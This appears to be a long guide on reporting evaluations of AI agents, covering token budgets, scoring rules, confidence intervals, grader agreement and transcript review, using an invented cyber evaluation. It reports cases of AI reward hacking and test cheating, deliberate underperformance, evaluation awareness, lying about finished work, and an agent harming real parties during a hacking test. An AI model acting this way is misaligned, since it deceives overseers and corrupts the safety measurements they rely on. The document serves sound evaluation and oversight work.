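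Tests of dangerous capabilities, like tests of safeguards, need a budget that matches the assumed attacker's resources. Evaluators should first describe the attacker, including how much money and time they have, and then convert the money into tokens at current prices. Even an attacker with little money may be able to afford a token budget much larger than an ordinary benchmark's. With a limit of 50 million tokens, AISI's runs cost about $10 on average and never more than $60.

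The risk of detection, as well as money, can limit how many attempts an attacker makes. Someone looking for a flaw in software on their own computer can fail a thousand times unnoticed, but someone attacking a bank's live network may trigger an alarm on the first try. For the attack on the bank, the single-run success rate is more relevant than pass@100. AISI's April evaluation didn't penalise agents for actions that would have set off alarms.

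For harm that an agent might cause in ordinary use, the number of attempts is the number of times people use it. If an agent performs a million tasks a day, a harmful behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 runs will occur about ten times a day on average.

The cost per success also depends on where the evaluator stops each run. AISI and Irregular found that this cost first falls as the limit rises, because very short runs rarely succeed, then climbs as the agent spends tokens on runs that have already gone wrong. They suggest using the lowest point to choose a budget. That is sensible for estimating the cheapest attack, but it could miss tasks that an agent solves only at greater expense, and those may matter more to a well-funded attacker.

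### What to disclose

For the invented evaluation, the budget section could look like this:

| Item | Disclosure |
|---|---|
| Assumed attacker | One skilled person with $1,000 and a month, who can retry unnoticed. |
| Limits | 5 million tokens (input, output and reasoning) or 8 hours per run; no step limit. Four separate runs per task. Within a run, the agent can submit any number of answers and learns whether each is correct. |
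| Amounts used | 816 million tokens in 240 runs, an average of 3.4 million. |
| Runs stopped by a limit | 96 (40%) by tokens and 6 (2.5%) by time. |
| Total cost | $1,440 at the list prices of 10 November, or $6 per run and $22 per success. |
| Score by budget | 17% at 1.25 million tokens, 22% at 2.5 million and 27% at 5 million, before the check for reward hacking. |
| Levelled off? | No. Of the 65 successes, 12 came after 2.5 million tokens, so the score is a lower bound. |

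These figures should worry the developer, who agreed to add safeguards if the success rate exceeded 35%. Each doubling of the budget has added five points. If that continued, the agent would pass 35% at 20 million tokens, and a full run of that length would cost about $35, which the assumed attacker could easily afford. The evaluators set the limit too low for the threat they had in mind and should repeat at least some of the tasks with a higher limit before anyone relies on the 27% result.

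Cost figures go out of date quickly, and some evaluators object to them for this reason. Kapoor and colleagues note that the price of OpenAI's o3 fell by 80% after its release. Readers can update a cost if the report gives the date of the prices and the token counts, with input and output tokens listed separately because providers charge different rates for them. Reports need dollar costs as well as token counts because prices vary widely between models. In the same study, output tokens cost $75 per million for Claude Opus 4.1 and $0.40 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, and ranking models by tokens gave very different results from ranking them by dollars.

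A developer may also consider its costs commercially sensitive, especially for an unreleased model. It can instead estimate the cost from the public prices of a similar model and name that model in the report. Withholding token counts is harder to justify once the model is on sale, because customers who pay by the token can see how many they used.

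## Reporting scores, lost runs and uncertainty

Suppose the evaluators register a second round of the cyber evaluation with the token limit raised to 20 million, and again run each of the 60 tasks four times. Of the 240 runs, 12 crash and the agent refuses 20. The grading program records 76 successes, and the two reviewers find that the agent reached 8 of them by a shortcut. Depending on how the evaluators count these runs, they can report a success rate from 28.3% to 36.5%. The developer has agreed to add safeguards if the rate exceeds 35%, so the counting rule could determine whether it adds them.

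### Who or what decides that a run succeeded

A report should first define success. In the cyber evaluation, the agent succeeds only if it retrieves a secret string, so it scores zero for completing nine steps of a ten-step attack. Partial credit would measure progress more finely, but an average of 50% could then come from an agent that finishes half its attacks or from one that gets halfway through all of them and finishes none. A report that uses partial credit should list the steps, their weights and the share of runs in which the agent finished the whole task.

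The code and a version number are enough to describe a program that compares two strings, but a language-model grader needs a longer description. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), the checklist for chemical and biological evaluations, covers the grader's base model, any modifications, the rubric, an example prompt and whether the grader scored each answer more than once. The report should also state whether anyone compared the grader with human judges, who those judges were and how well they agreed. The AAIMES Network's *What information should AI evaluators share?* adds the extent of human auditing, because a grader that misclassifies refusals can bias the whole result.

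The percentage of cases on which two graders agree can make a useless grader look good. If people judge 5 of 100 transcripts harmful, a grader that labels every transcript harmless agrees with them 95% of the time. Researchers therefore usually report Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the useless grader.

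Published kappa values vary widely. In *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), a test of a policy assistant for students, GPT-5.4 gave the answers 72% of the available marks for correctness and people gave them 62%, with a kappa of only 0.144. The average marks for grounding in the source documents were almost identical, but kappa was still only 0.400. Similar averages are therefore poor evidence that a grader and people agree about individual cases.

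Agreement with human graders also depends on which model does the grading. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) compared three models' grades with a human consensus on responses to users who showed signs of psychosis. Kappa was 0.56 for Kimi and 0.75 for Gemini. A majority vote of the three models reached 0.74, no better than Gemini alone, and its agreement on individual criteria ranged from 0.34 to 0.97. An overall kappa can therefore hide low agreement on individual criteria.

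People also disagree with each other, so a grader's agreement with people is best compared with people's agreement with each other. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), the two were close, with a kappa of 0.71 between the grader and people and 0.76 between pairs of people. Readers should also check how researchers treated unclear cases. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) reports agreement values of 0.84 to 0.92 for grading an agent's subgoals one at a time, but the researchers counted ambiguous cases as agreement, which raises the values.

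*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) is a good model for disclosure. Two people labelled 60 items without seeing any grader's output, half of them only after the researchers had finalized the grading prompt. On each half, a grader needed a kappa of at least 0.70, and people could reject no more than 15% of its "lie" labels. GPT-5.1 passed, with a kappa of 0.815 over all 60 items. People rejected 9.3% of its lie labels, and it changed one label when it graded everything three times. The 9.3% depends on how common lies were among those 60 items, so if agents lie less often in the main evaluation, a larger share of the lie labels will be wrong.

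Human graders' expectations can bias their scores. According to *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, trial reports should state whether the people who assessed outcomes knew which treatment each patient received, since this knowledge can affect subjective judgements. Evaluators of AI agents can easily guard against this bias by removing the agent's name from transcripts before anyone grades them.

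### A flow diagram for runs

CONSORT's flow diagram follows patients from enrolment to analysis. Patients who drop out are unlikely to be representative of the rest, as *Reporting of participant flow diagrams in published reports of randomized trials* explains. The same is probably true of runs. A long run has more chances to crash than a short one, and an agent is more likely to refuse the most dangerous tasks. For the cyber evaluation, the diagram could take this form:

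| Stage | Runs |
|---|---|
| Planned and started (60 tasks, four runs each) | 240 |
| → Crashed, and crashed again when repeated | 12 |
| → Refused by the agent | 20 |
| → Completed | 208 |
| Completed runs: failures | 132 |
| Completed runs: successes recorded by the program | 76 |
| → By a shortcut | 8 |
| → By doing the task | 68 |
| Runs at any stage with a harmful act outside the task | 0 |

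Harmful acts need their own count because they can happen in any run, including a successful one. An agent might retrieve the string and also try to reach a computer outside the test. Hopewell and colleagues require trial reports to explain how researchers looked for harms. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* cites a review in which 28% of 184 drug trials in leading journals gave no details of how they had collected data on harms. In this evaluation, the evaluators could state that they checked the firewall log and searched all 240 transcripts.

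The diagram lets readers calculate the score under any counting rule:

| Counting rule | Score |
|---|---|
| Shortcuts fail, every run counts | 68/240 = 28.3% |
| Shortcuts fail, crashes dropped | 68/228 = 29.8% |
| Shortcuts succeed, every run counts | 76/240 = 31.7% |
| Shortcuts fail, crashes and refusals dropped | 68/208 = 32.7% |
| Shortcuts succeed, crashes dropped | 76/228 = 33.3% |
| Shortcuts succeed, crashes and refusals dropped | 76/208 = 36.5% |

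Each of these is defensible. The network may have caused a crash. A refusal reveals little about what the agent could do if it tried. Even a shortcut may deserve credit in a hacking test, since real attackers also look for unintended routes. The evaluators therefore had to fix the rule before the first run. Their protocol counts shortcuts, refusals and repeated crashes as failures, so the score is 28.3%. It also requires a second score that counts every lost run as a success, which is 100/240, or 41.7%. The two scores fall on different sides of 35%, so the result is inconclusive and the developer has to add the safeguards.

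Trial statisticians have a similar default, intention-to-treat analysis, which counts every patient in their assigned group, whatever happened afterwards. This preserves the balance that random assignment created between the groups. An evaluation of a single agent has no groups to balance, but dropping runs can still change what it measures. If the 20 refusals were all four runs on each of five tasks, dropping them would leave 55 tasks, probably without the most dangerous ones. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* also advises researchers to define exactly who was in each analysis and to avoid labels such as "modified intention-to-treat", which is as vague as "valid runs" is in an agent evaluation.

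Researchers who evaluate agents don't all score unfinished runs the same way. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, counted timeouts and unrecoverable errors as wrong answers because they would be failures in real use. Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, scored only the runs in which the agent submitted an answer in time. They gave a coding agent four scientific tasks in hundreds of configurations, with five runs of each. In 42% of configurations, some runs finished and others didn't.

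Counting unfinished runs differently can change the results a great deal. The agents that finished closed 85% of the gap between the language model alone and a specialist model on RNA folding, and 84% on classifying DNA sequences. But the agents finished only 62% of the RNA runs, compared with 89% of the DNA runs. If an unfinished run counts as no improvement, the figures fall to about 53% and 75%. Readers can calculate the adjusted figures only because Wiedmann and colleagues published the completion rates.

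### Confidence intervals and repeated runs

A score is an estimate even when the counting rule is fixed. For an agent that succeeds on 83 of 100 tasks, the AAIMES Network gives a 95% confidence interval of about 74% to 89%. Intervals calculated this way contain the true rate in about 95% of evaluations. The figures match Wilson's method. The familiar formula, p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), gives 76% to 90% here, but Wilson's method works better for rates near 0% or 100%.

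If someone repeated the evaluation with similar questions, the new score would fall outside the original interval about one time in six, because the repeat would have chance variation of its own. The AAIMES Network is therefore slightly too optimistic in describing the interval as the range of scores to expect from such a repeat.

Checking whether two agents' intervals overlap is a crude way to compare them if both attempted the same tasks. Mustahsan and colleagues recommend McNemar's test, which uses only the tasks on which one agent succeeded and the other failed. If the first agent alone solved a tasks and the second alone solved b, the test statistic is

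χ² = (|a − b| − 1)² / (a + b)

Suppose the second agent solves the same 83 tasks as the first and seven more. Its interval is 83% to 94%, which overlaps the first agent's. But the statistic is (7 − 1)²/7 = 5.1, above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level.

These calculations assume one run per task. Repeated runs of a task are not independent, because a task that defeats the agent once will probably defeat it again. The protocol's formula for the standard error allows for this. The same correction can be expressed as a smaller, effective number of runs:

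effective runs = n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

Here n is the actual number of runs, m is the number of runs per task, and r is the correlation written as ρ in the protocol's formula. With m = 4 and r = 0.5, the cyber evaluation's 240 runs are equivalent to 240/2.5 = 96 independent runs.

The correction changes the conclusion. If the evaluators treat the 240 runs as independent, the interval around 28.3% is 22.6% to 34.0%, entirely below the threshold. With the correction, it is 19.3% to 37.3%, and the result would be inconclusive even if no run had been lost.

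A correlation of 0.5 is a reasonable assumption. Mustahsan and colleagues ran two OpenAI models 64 times on each GAIA benchmark question and found correlations from 0.30, for GPT-4o on the hardest questions, to 0.77, for GPT-5 on easier ones. At either extreme, the cyber evaluation's interval would reach above 35%. Hacking tasks may behave differently, so evaluators should estimate r from their own runs. But four runs per task give only a rough estimate. Mustahsan and colleagues needed 8 to 16 runs per question on structured tasks and at least 32 on complex reasoning. Evaluators with fewer runs can report the interval for several values of r.

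Mustahsan and colleagues treat a high r as a good sign because it means the agent behaves predictably on each task. A high r also means that repeating the same tasks adds little information about the average score. Both are reasons to report r along with the score.

### These tasks, or tasks like them

The right interval also depends on which tasks the claim covers. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) report *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-3) distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is performance on exactly the items in the test, so its only uncertainty comes from variation between runs. Generalized accuracy is performance on all the items that could have been in the test, so its interval is wider because it also depends on which items happened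 to be included.

Applied to the cyber evaluation, with r = 0.5, the distinction gives these intervals:

| Target | 95% interval around 28.3% |
|---|---|
| The same 60 tasks | 24.3% to 32.4% |
| Similar tasks | 19.3% to 37.3% |

The interval calculated as if all 240 runs were independent falls between these two and is wrong for both targets. The protocol's claim is about "multi-step cyber tasks of this kind", so the evaluators need the wider of the two. Even that interval covers only tasks that the same people might have written in the same way, and it doesn't account for differences between those tasks and real networks.

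Keller and colleagues tested 22 language models on three question-and-answer benchmarks, not on agent tasks. NIST's *New Report* points out that some pairs of models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The evaluator can then conclude that one model did better on this test, but not that it would do better on another test of the same kind.

They also tried generalized linear mixed models, a type of regression that estimates each question's difficulty and each language model's ability. This gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simple averaging did, but required more assumptions. The regression can also separate differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question. A set of models averaged roughly 83% on two tasks, one with word problems about small tables and one about logical validity. On the table task, the models'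 results on a given question were more consistent from run to run, but their performance varied more between questions than it did on the logic task.

An interval calculated from tasks and runs leaves out the harness. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed 22 agent benchmarks to find how much of the variation in scores reflected lasting differences between models. They call this share reliability. With an unlimited number of similar tasks, the reliability of a ranking of models on one benchmark would be

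V(model) / (V(model) + V(model × harness)/h)

where V(model) is the variance due to lasting differences between models, V(model × harness) is the variance due to some models suiting some harnesses better, and h is the number of harnesses. The number of tasks has dropped out of the formula, so more tasks can't remove the uncertainty about the harness.

In their data, adding any number of tasks would have raised reliability by at most about 0.10. Reliability was 0.94 to 0.99 for rankings of complete agents, each a model in a particular harness, but 0.15 to 0.84 for rankings of the underlying models. The cyber evaluation used only version 15 of one harness, so its interval applies to the model in that harness and may be far too narrow for a claim about the model itself.

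### What an average hides

Suppose two agents each succeed in 70% of runs. One always solves the same seven tasks out of ten, and the other has a 70% chance on every task. Users can avoid the three tasks the first agent fails, but they can't predict when the second will fail. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures this difference with a consistency index, which is the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the agent's success rate on a task. The first agent scores 1 and the second 0.16.

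Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes an earlier stage of the study, with 14 models and over 500 benchmark runs. The current version covers 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, and runs each task five times. The benchmarks were GAIA and a simulation of airline customer service. Accuracy rose substantially over that period, but overall reliability, which combines consistency, robustness to changes in conditions, and the accuracy of the agent's stated confidence, improved only slightly. Consistency was low for all the models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

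Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to approach a task. The consistency index may also explain part of the difference, because it counts an agent that fails a task every time as perfectly consistent. Readers therefore need the success rate as well as the index. With only five runs per task, the index is also slightly too high, and an agent whose results were coin flips would average 0.2 instead of 0. The study used only one harness per benchmark, so another harness might give different results.

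Grading errors also distorted some of these measures. If the answer key is wrong, an agent that is confident and right looks overconfident. Earlier research had found mistakes in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used the other 26 for their main results. Agents were more accurate on those 26 tasks, and their stated confidence matched their results better.

An average also gives every failure the same weight, whether the agent returned a file in the wrong format or deleted a company's database. Rabanser and colleagues used a language model to check the customer-service transcripts for broken rules and rate how serious each violation was. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation. They report safety separately from overall reliability, because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1% would still get a high average.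 A report on a dangerous behaviour should also list the worst incidents individually.

### When nothing harmful happens

Evaluations often find no severe incidents. Suppose a propensity evaluation records no harmful act in 300 independent runs. If the true rate were p, the chance of that result would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 1%. The evaluators can therefore report 1% as a 95% upper bound on the rate. For n runs, the bound is about 3/n.

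If the 300 runs are five on each of 60 tasks and r = 0.5, they are equivalent to 300/3 = 100 independent runs, and the bound rises to about 3%. This figure is rough, and a beta-binomial model, which lets the rate differ between tasks, gives about 2.2% with the same correlation. The larger problem is that evaluators can't estimate r for a behaviour they never observed. It is safest to also report the bound for the worst case, r = 1, which is nearly 5%.

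Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, turns the calculation round and derives how many trials a safety claim needs. In red-teaming, testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. One standard is that a system with harm rate p should have less than a 5% chance of passing with no harmful result, which requires

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

A second standard compares two possible harm rates, p and p/2. A clean result in n trials multiplies the odds of the higher rate by [(1 − p)/(1 − p/2)]ⁿ. The last column of the table gives the number of trials needed to cut those odds tenfold.

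| Harm rate to rule out | Trials for less than a 5% chance of a false pass | Trials to cut the odds tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 458 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,602 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,049 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 460,514 |

The largest of the eight public test suites that Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts, which is more than enough to rule out a harm rate of 1 in 100 but too few to rule out 1 in 1,000. These figures assume independent trials. With five runs per task and r = 0.5, the requirement in the first row rises from 299 trials to about 900 runs on 180 tasks. Kaur acknowledges that the mathematics is elementary, but evaluators can use it to work out before the first run which claims a clean result could support.

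The report must also state what counts as one trial. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's Claude 2 model card, which reports that 4 of 328 prompts produced a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all. The published count gives an interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts that led to at least one such response. But users receive single responses, and nobody can calculate the rate per response from the model card.

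Skilled testers can learn more from fewer trials. Suppose, for illustration, that an expert's attack campaign would succeed against 90% of unsafe systems and only 10% of safe ones. One failed campaign then divides the odds that the system is unsafe by nine, about as much as 4,400 harmless responses to fixed prompts would when the rate in question is 1 in 1,000. If the campaign would also succeed against 85% of safe systems, its failure cuts the odds by only a third. A campaign of a hundred attempts, each building on the last, counts as one trial.

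To use this argument, testers need to know how often their method succeeds against a system that is unsafe. They can measure this on a positive control, a model known to have the dangerous ability or behaviour. Kaur writes that developers routinely build such models but almost never publish the success rate. Even a published rate would be too high for an agent that recognised the evaluation and behaved better than the control.

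## Reading transcripts to check what a score means

Evaluators can count successes correctly, calculate a proper confidence interval and still publish a misleading score. In July 2026 AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking challenge in which the agent had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of the 43 runs the agent went beyond the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations, but a tally of successes would have missed all nine cases.

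### Which way each hazard pushes the score

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, read hundreds of transcripts and compared what they found with other evaluators' reports. Their examples cover much the same hazards as the list in OpenAI's playbook:

| Hazard | Usual effect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Raises a capability score | An agent copies a bug fix from later entries in the project's history. |
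| Contamination (the answer was in the training data, or the agent finds it during the run) | Raises a capability score | An agent finds the secret string for a hacking challenge in a blog post. |
| Refusals | Lower a capability score | An agent stops working on a task without giving a reason. |
| Broken tasks, tools or graders | Lower a capability score | A scoring error made METR underestimate Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16%. |
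| Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging | Lowers a capability score | OpenAI's o3 reasons that a high physics score will bring a penalty, so it should answer incorrectly. |
| Evaluation awareness | Makes behaviour look better than it would be in use | An agent follows a rule because it suspects a test. |

There is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out. Evaluators need to read transcripts of both successes and failures, because reviewing only successes can only lower the score and reviewing only failures can only raise it. Failures deserve more attention than they usually get. Kirgis and colleagues cite benchmarks in which tool errors accounted for at least half of the failed tasks.

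Even when an agent passes the tests without cheating, its work may not be good enough to use. Kirgis and colleagues cite a finding that project maintainers would reject about half of the code changes that pass the tests in SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs.

### How reviewers work

Kirgis and colleagues advise evaluators to decide first what the review is for, because this determines which mistakes matter most. If the aim is to find rare disasters, such as a deleted database, the review should miss as few cases as possible. False alarms do little harm here because a person can check each one. If the aim is to estimate how often something happens, false alarms and missed cases both distort the estimate.

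The next decision is which transcripts to read. METR runs each of its tasks six times, which produces about 1,000 transcripts per model. Language models, keyword searches and staff flag possible reward hacking. Several people then check the flagged runs and decide whether to change the scores. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the whole evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks.

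Larger collections of transcripts need more automation. In four incidents during other cyber evaluations, Claude models reached the real internet after being told they were in a simulation without it. Anthropic then scanned its transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The review found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. This is encouraging, but four incidents are too few to measure what share a review misses. A review that missed half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time.

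Reviewers also need written criteria. Kirgis and colleagues suggest starting with a broad question, such as whether the agent cheated, and reading examples to refine it into a list of necessary and sufficient conditions. Whoever applies the list must see the agent's full instructions, since a shortcut is only a violation if the task ruled it out. Reviewers also can't rely on the agent's own account of what it did. When Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave GPT-5.5 an impossible programming task, the model lied about completing it in 29% of samples.

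If a language model does the reading, people should check its labels on transcripts that nobody used to write the criteria. The report can then give the model's recall, the share of real cases it catches, and its precision, the share of its flags that are correct. Recall depends heavily on how obvious the cases are. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), a model that reviewed transcripts from the company's internal use of its agents gave a high severity rating to 97.6% of clearly serious cases but only 69% of borderline ones. People mainly read the highly rated transcripts, so they would probably never have seen many of the borderline cases.

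Finally, the evaluators apply the protocol's counting rule to the confirmed cases. Kirgis and colleagues recommend first counting how often a behaviour occurs in successful and in failed runs. If nearly all the reward hacking happened in runs that failed anyway, it hardly inflated the score.

### METR's time horizons

METR's time horizon expresses an agent's ability as the length of a task. METR contracts skilled people to attempt its tasks, records how long they take, and fits a curve for the agent's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t:

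P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/H)ᵇ)

Here b determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. H is the 50% time horizon, because the chance of success is one half when t = H.

A two-hour time horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent can work alone. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, so an agent's chance on a particular two-hour task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and the human times are closer to those of a new hire than of someone who already knows the project.

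METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the successes came from reward hacking, and correcting for these lowered the estimate to about 6 hours, as OpenAI reports. Running each task more times would have narrowed the interval around the inflated estimate without exposing the reward hacking.

The next case was more extreme. METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same type of harness. In one task, the agent extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

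| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Drop | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement, and its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Dropping the runs where the agent took a shortcut left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. Counting them as failures could understate the agent's ability, because it might have been able to do the tasks properly. It would be best to close the loophole and run those tasks again. METR instead relied on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

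### Cheating in US government evaluations

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, built an AI tool to search its past transcripts for cheating. In *Cheating on AI agent evaluations* (2025), Hamin and Edelman define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how evaluators implemented it, in a way that undermines the measurement. They found these rates:

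| Benchmark | What the agents did | Transcripts with a success due to cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking challenges) | Searched the internet for answers and walkthroughs | At least 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | Looked up or installed newer versions of the code | At least 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks in order to pass the tests | At least 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, internal version (known security flaws) | Crashed the server instead of exploiting the flaw | At least 4.8% |

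The figures are lower bounds because the tool may have missed cases. They are also shares of all transcripts, but the effect on a score depends on the share of successes that came from cheating. If agents had succeeded in 20% of the CVE-Bench runs, for example, cheating would account for nearly a quarter of those successes.

Evaluators also need to agree on what agents are allowed to do. Looking up a newer version of a program is normal for an engineer, but it defeats the purpose of a test if that version contains the answer. Hamin and Edelman therefore recommend stating the rules in the prompt and agreeing on standard rules for each benchmark, as well as closing loopholes and reading transcripts.

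### Finding the broken tasks in a benchmark

Kirgis and colleagues tried their method on 13 models' results from the airline section of τ-Bench, in which an agent serves a simulated customer, consults a database and follows a policy document. They gave two language models the instructions, the transcript, the agent's answer and the expected answer, but not the grade, and had them judge whether the agent's answer should have counted as correct. The researchers then checked each question themselves.

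They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine, the policy was inconsistent with the expected answer. Eight had ambiguous instructions for the simulated customer, and another eight had database or grading errors. When they removed these tasks, the models' average pass^5 (success in all five runs) rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

These averages imply that the models scored only about 1.6% on the faulty tasks, so even an excellent agent would have had trouble scoring much above 50% on the full benchmark. The researchers developed their criteria partly from tasks that almost every agent failed. This is a sensible way to find impossible tasks but is less likely to find tasks that are too easy to pass, so the corrected score may be somewhat high. Still, an earlier study had independently found many of the same faults.

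The transcripts also showed how often each model gave in when the simulated customer pressed for an exception to the policy, as happens in 13 of the sound tasks. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had similar pass^5 scores, but GPT-4 Turbo gave in about four times as often, which would matter to an airline choosing between them.

One objection is that evaluators with a fixed budget should run more tasks instead, since language models that read transcripts also make mistakes. Kirgis and colleagues reply that looking for one behaviour in a finished transcript is much easier than completing a long task, and that the reviewing model needs to read each transcript only a few times. They don't compare the costs directly, but the airline benchmark strongly supports their case, because adding tasks with the same error rate would have left the score just as wrong.

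### When the agent suspects a test

Apollo tested whether GPT-5.5 would underperform on purpose. The model learned that a high score might lead its developer to remove the ability or block its release. It still answered 99.6% of questions correctly. But 52% of the samples contained moderate or stronger signs that the model suspected an alignment evaluation, compared with 0% when it had no reason to underperform. In some samples, the model named the type of test.

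The result is more reassuring than the 52% might suggest, because the model was right in at least 99.2% of the other 48% of samples, even if every wrong answer came from them. Apollo had previously found deliberate underperformance in GPT-5 and in a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, so its methods can detect the behaviour in some models. But the 52% doesn't count any suspicion the model didn't write down, and the contrast with 0% suggests that the incentive made the model suspect a test.

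UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Anthropic's own figure for Mythos 5.2 is 43%, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). AISI counted cases in which the model considered the possibility, while Anthropic examined the model's internal activity and counted transcripts in which awareness appeared to shape a choice. A report that gives a rate of evaluation awareness should therefore define what the rate counts.

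Cheema mainly objects that Anthropic reports how often awareness occurs but says little about how much it changes behaviour, or in which direction. Readers need the size of the effect to adjust their confidence in the safety results. In the earlier example, 300 independent runs without a harmful act gave an upper bound of about 1%. If 52% of the transcripts contain signs of suspicion, excluding them leaves 144 runs and raises the bound to 2%. At 96%, only 12 runs remain and the bound is 22%. These bounds also assume that the agent suspected nothing in the remaining runs and that their scenarios were as demanding as those in the excluded runs.

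Good behaviour from an agent that suspects a test only supports the claim that it behaves well when it suspects one. Harmful behaviour is easier to interpret. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the July incident in simulations. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was attacking were simulated, but its reasons were invalid. It also attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Other developers' models behaved similarly. The researchers recommend treating harmful behaviour as important evidence even when the agent reasons that the situation is a simulation.

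Medical trials offer only a partial solution. If being in a blinded trial makes patients take better care of themselves, much of the effect cancels out when researchers compare the groups. An evaluation of a single agent has no second group, so if the agent behaves better because it suspects a test, the score includes that improvement. Comparing two agents may not help, because they can suspect tests at different rates. Across Apollo's tests, 22.1% of GPT-5.5's samples contained moderate or stronger signs of suspicion, compared with 17.3% for a pre-release version of GPT-5.4 and 11.7% for one of GPT-5.3 Codex.

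Evaluators can run the same scenario in more and less realistic versions and report how the behaviour changes. They can also measure realism. OpenAI built a simulator that imitates the tools its coding agents use, then asked another model to pick the real transcript from a pair. The model chose correctly 52.5% of the time, barely better than guessing. This is better evidence than an evaluator's impression, though it doesn't prove that the agent under test was equally uncertain.

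Blinding outcome assessors carries over more easily. Evaluators can remove the agent's name. They can also hide the grade from reviewers who judge whether a task is sound, as in the airline study.

### What to disclose

For the second round of the invented cyber evaluation, the review section could look like this:

| Item | Disclosure |
|---|---|
| Transcripts read | Two people independently read all 76 recorded successes and all 132 failures. A language model searched all 240 transcripts for harmful acts. |
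| Criteria | Written before the final runs and attached, with examples from the tuning tasks. |
| Agreement | The readers agreed on 73 of the 76 successes (kappa 0.80). A third person settled the other three. |
| Reward hacking | Eight cases, each described in an appendix. Counting them as failures lowers the score from 31.7% to 28.3%. |
| Effect of disagreement | The score would be between 27.5% and 28.8% however the three disputed cases were settled. |
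| Contamination | The tasks are unpublished. The firewall log shows no successful outside connection. |
| Broken tasks and tools | Tool errors caused 9 of the 132 failures (6.8%), below the protocol's limit of a tenth. |
| Refusals | 20 runs, listed by task. |
| Deliberate underperformance | The readers found no reasoning about failing on purpose. |
| Evaluation awareness | The prompt tells the agent that this is an authorised exercise, so the result is not evidence about its behaviour in real use. |
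| Access to reasoning | The readers saw the full reasoning text. The public appendix contains only excerpts. |

Reading all the failures takes time, but a sample might not have shown whether tool errors exceeded the protocol's limit. If the readers had checked 40 failures and found three tool errors, the true share could have been anywhere from about 3% to 20%, and the limit falls within that range.

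### What transcripts can't settle

Outsiders often can't repeat a transcript review. METR read GPT-5.6 Sol's raw reasoning under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the published report. METR states that OpenAI's review didn't change the report's conclusions, but readers can't check the reasoning. A report should at least state whether reviewers saw the full reasoning, a summary or only the agent's actions, because this affects what they could have found. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors that read a model's reasoning generally detect more than those that see only its actions.

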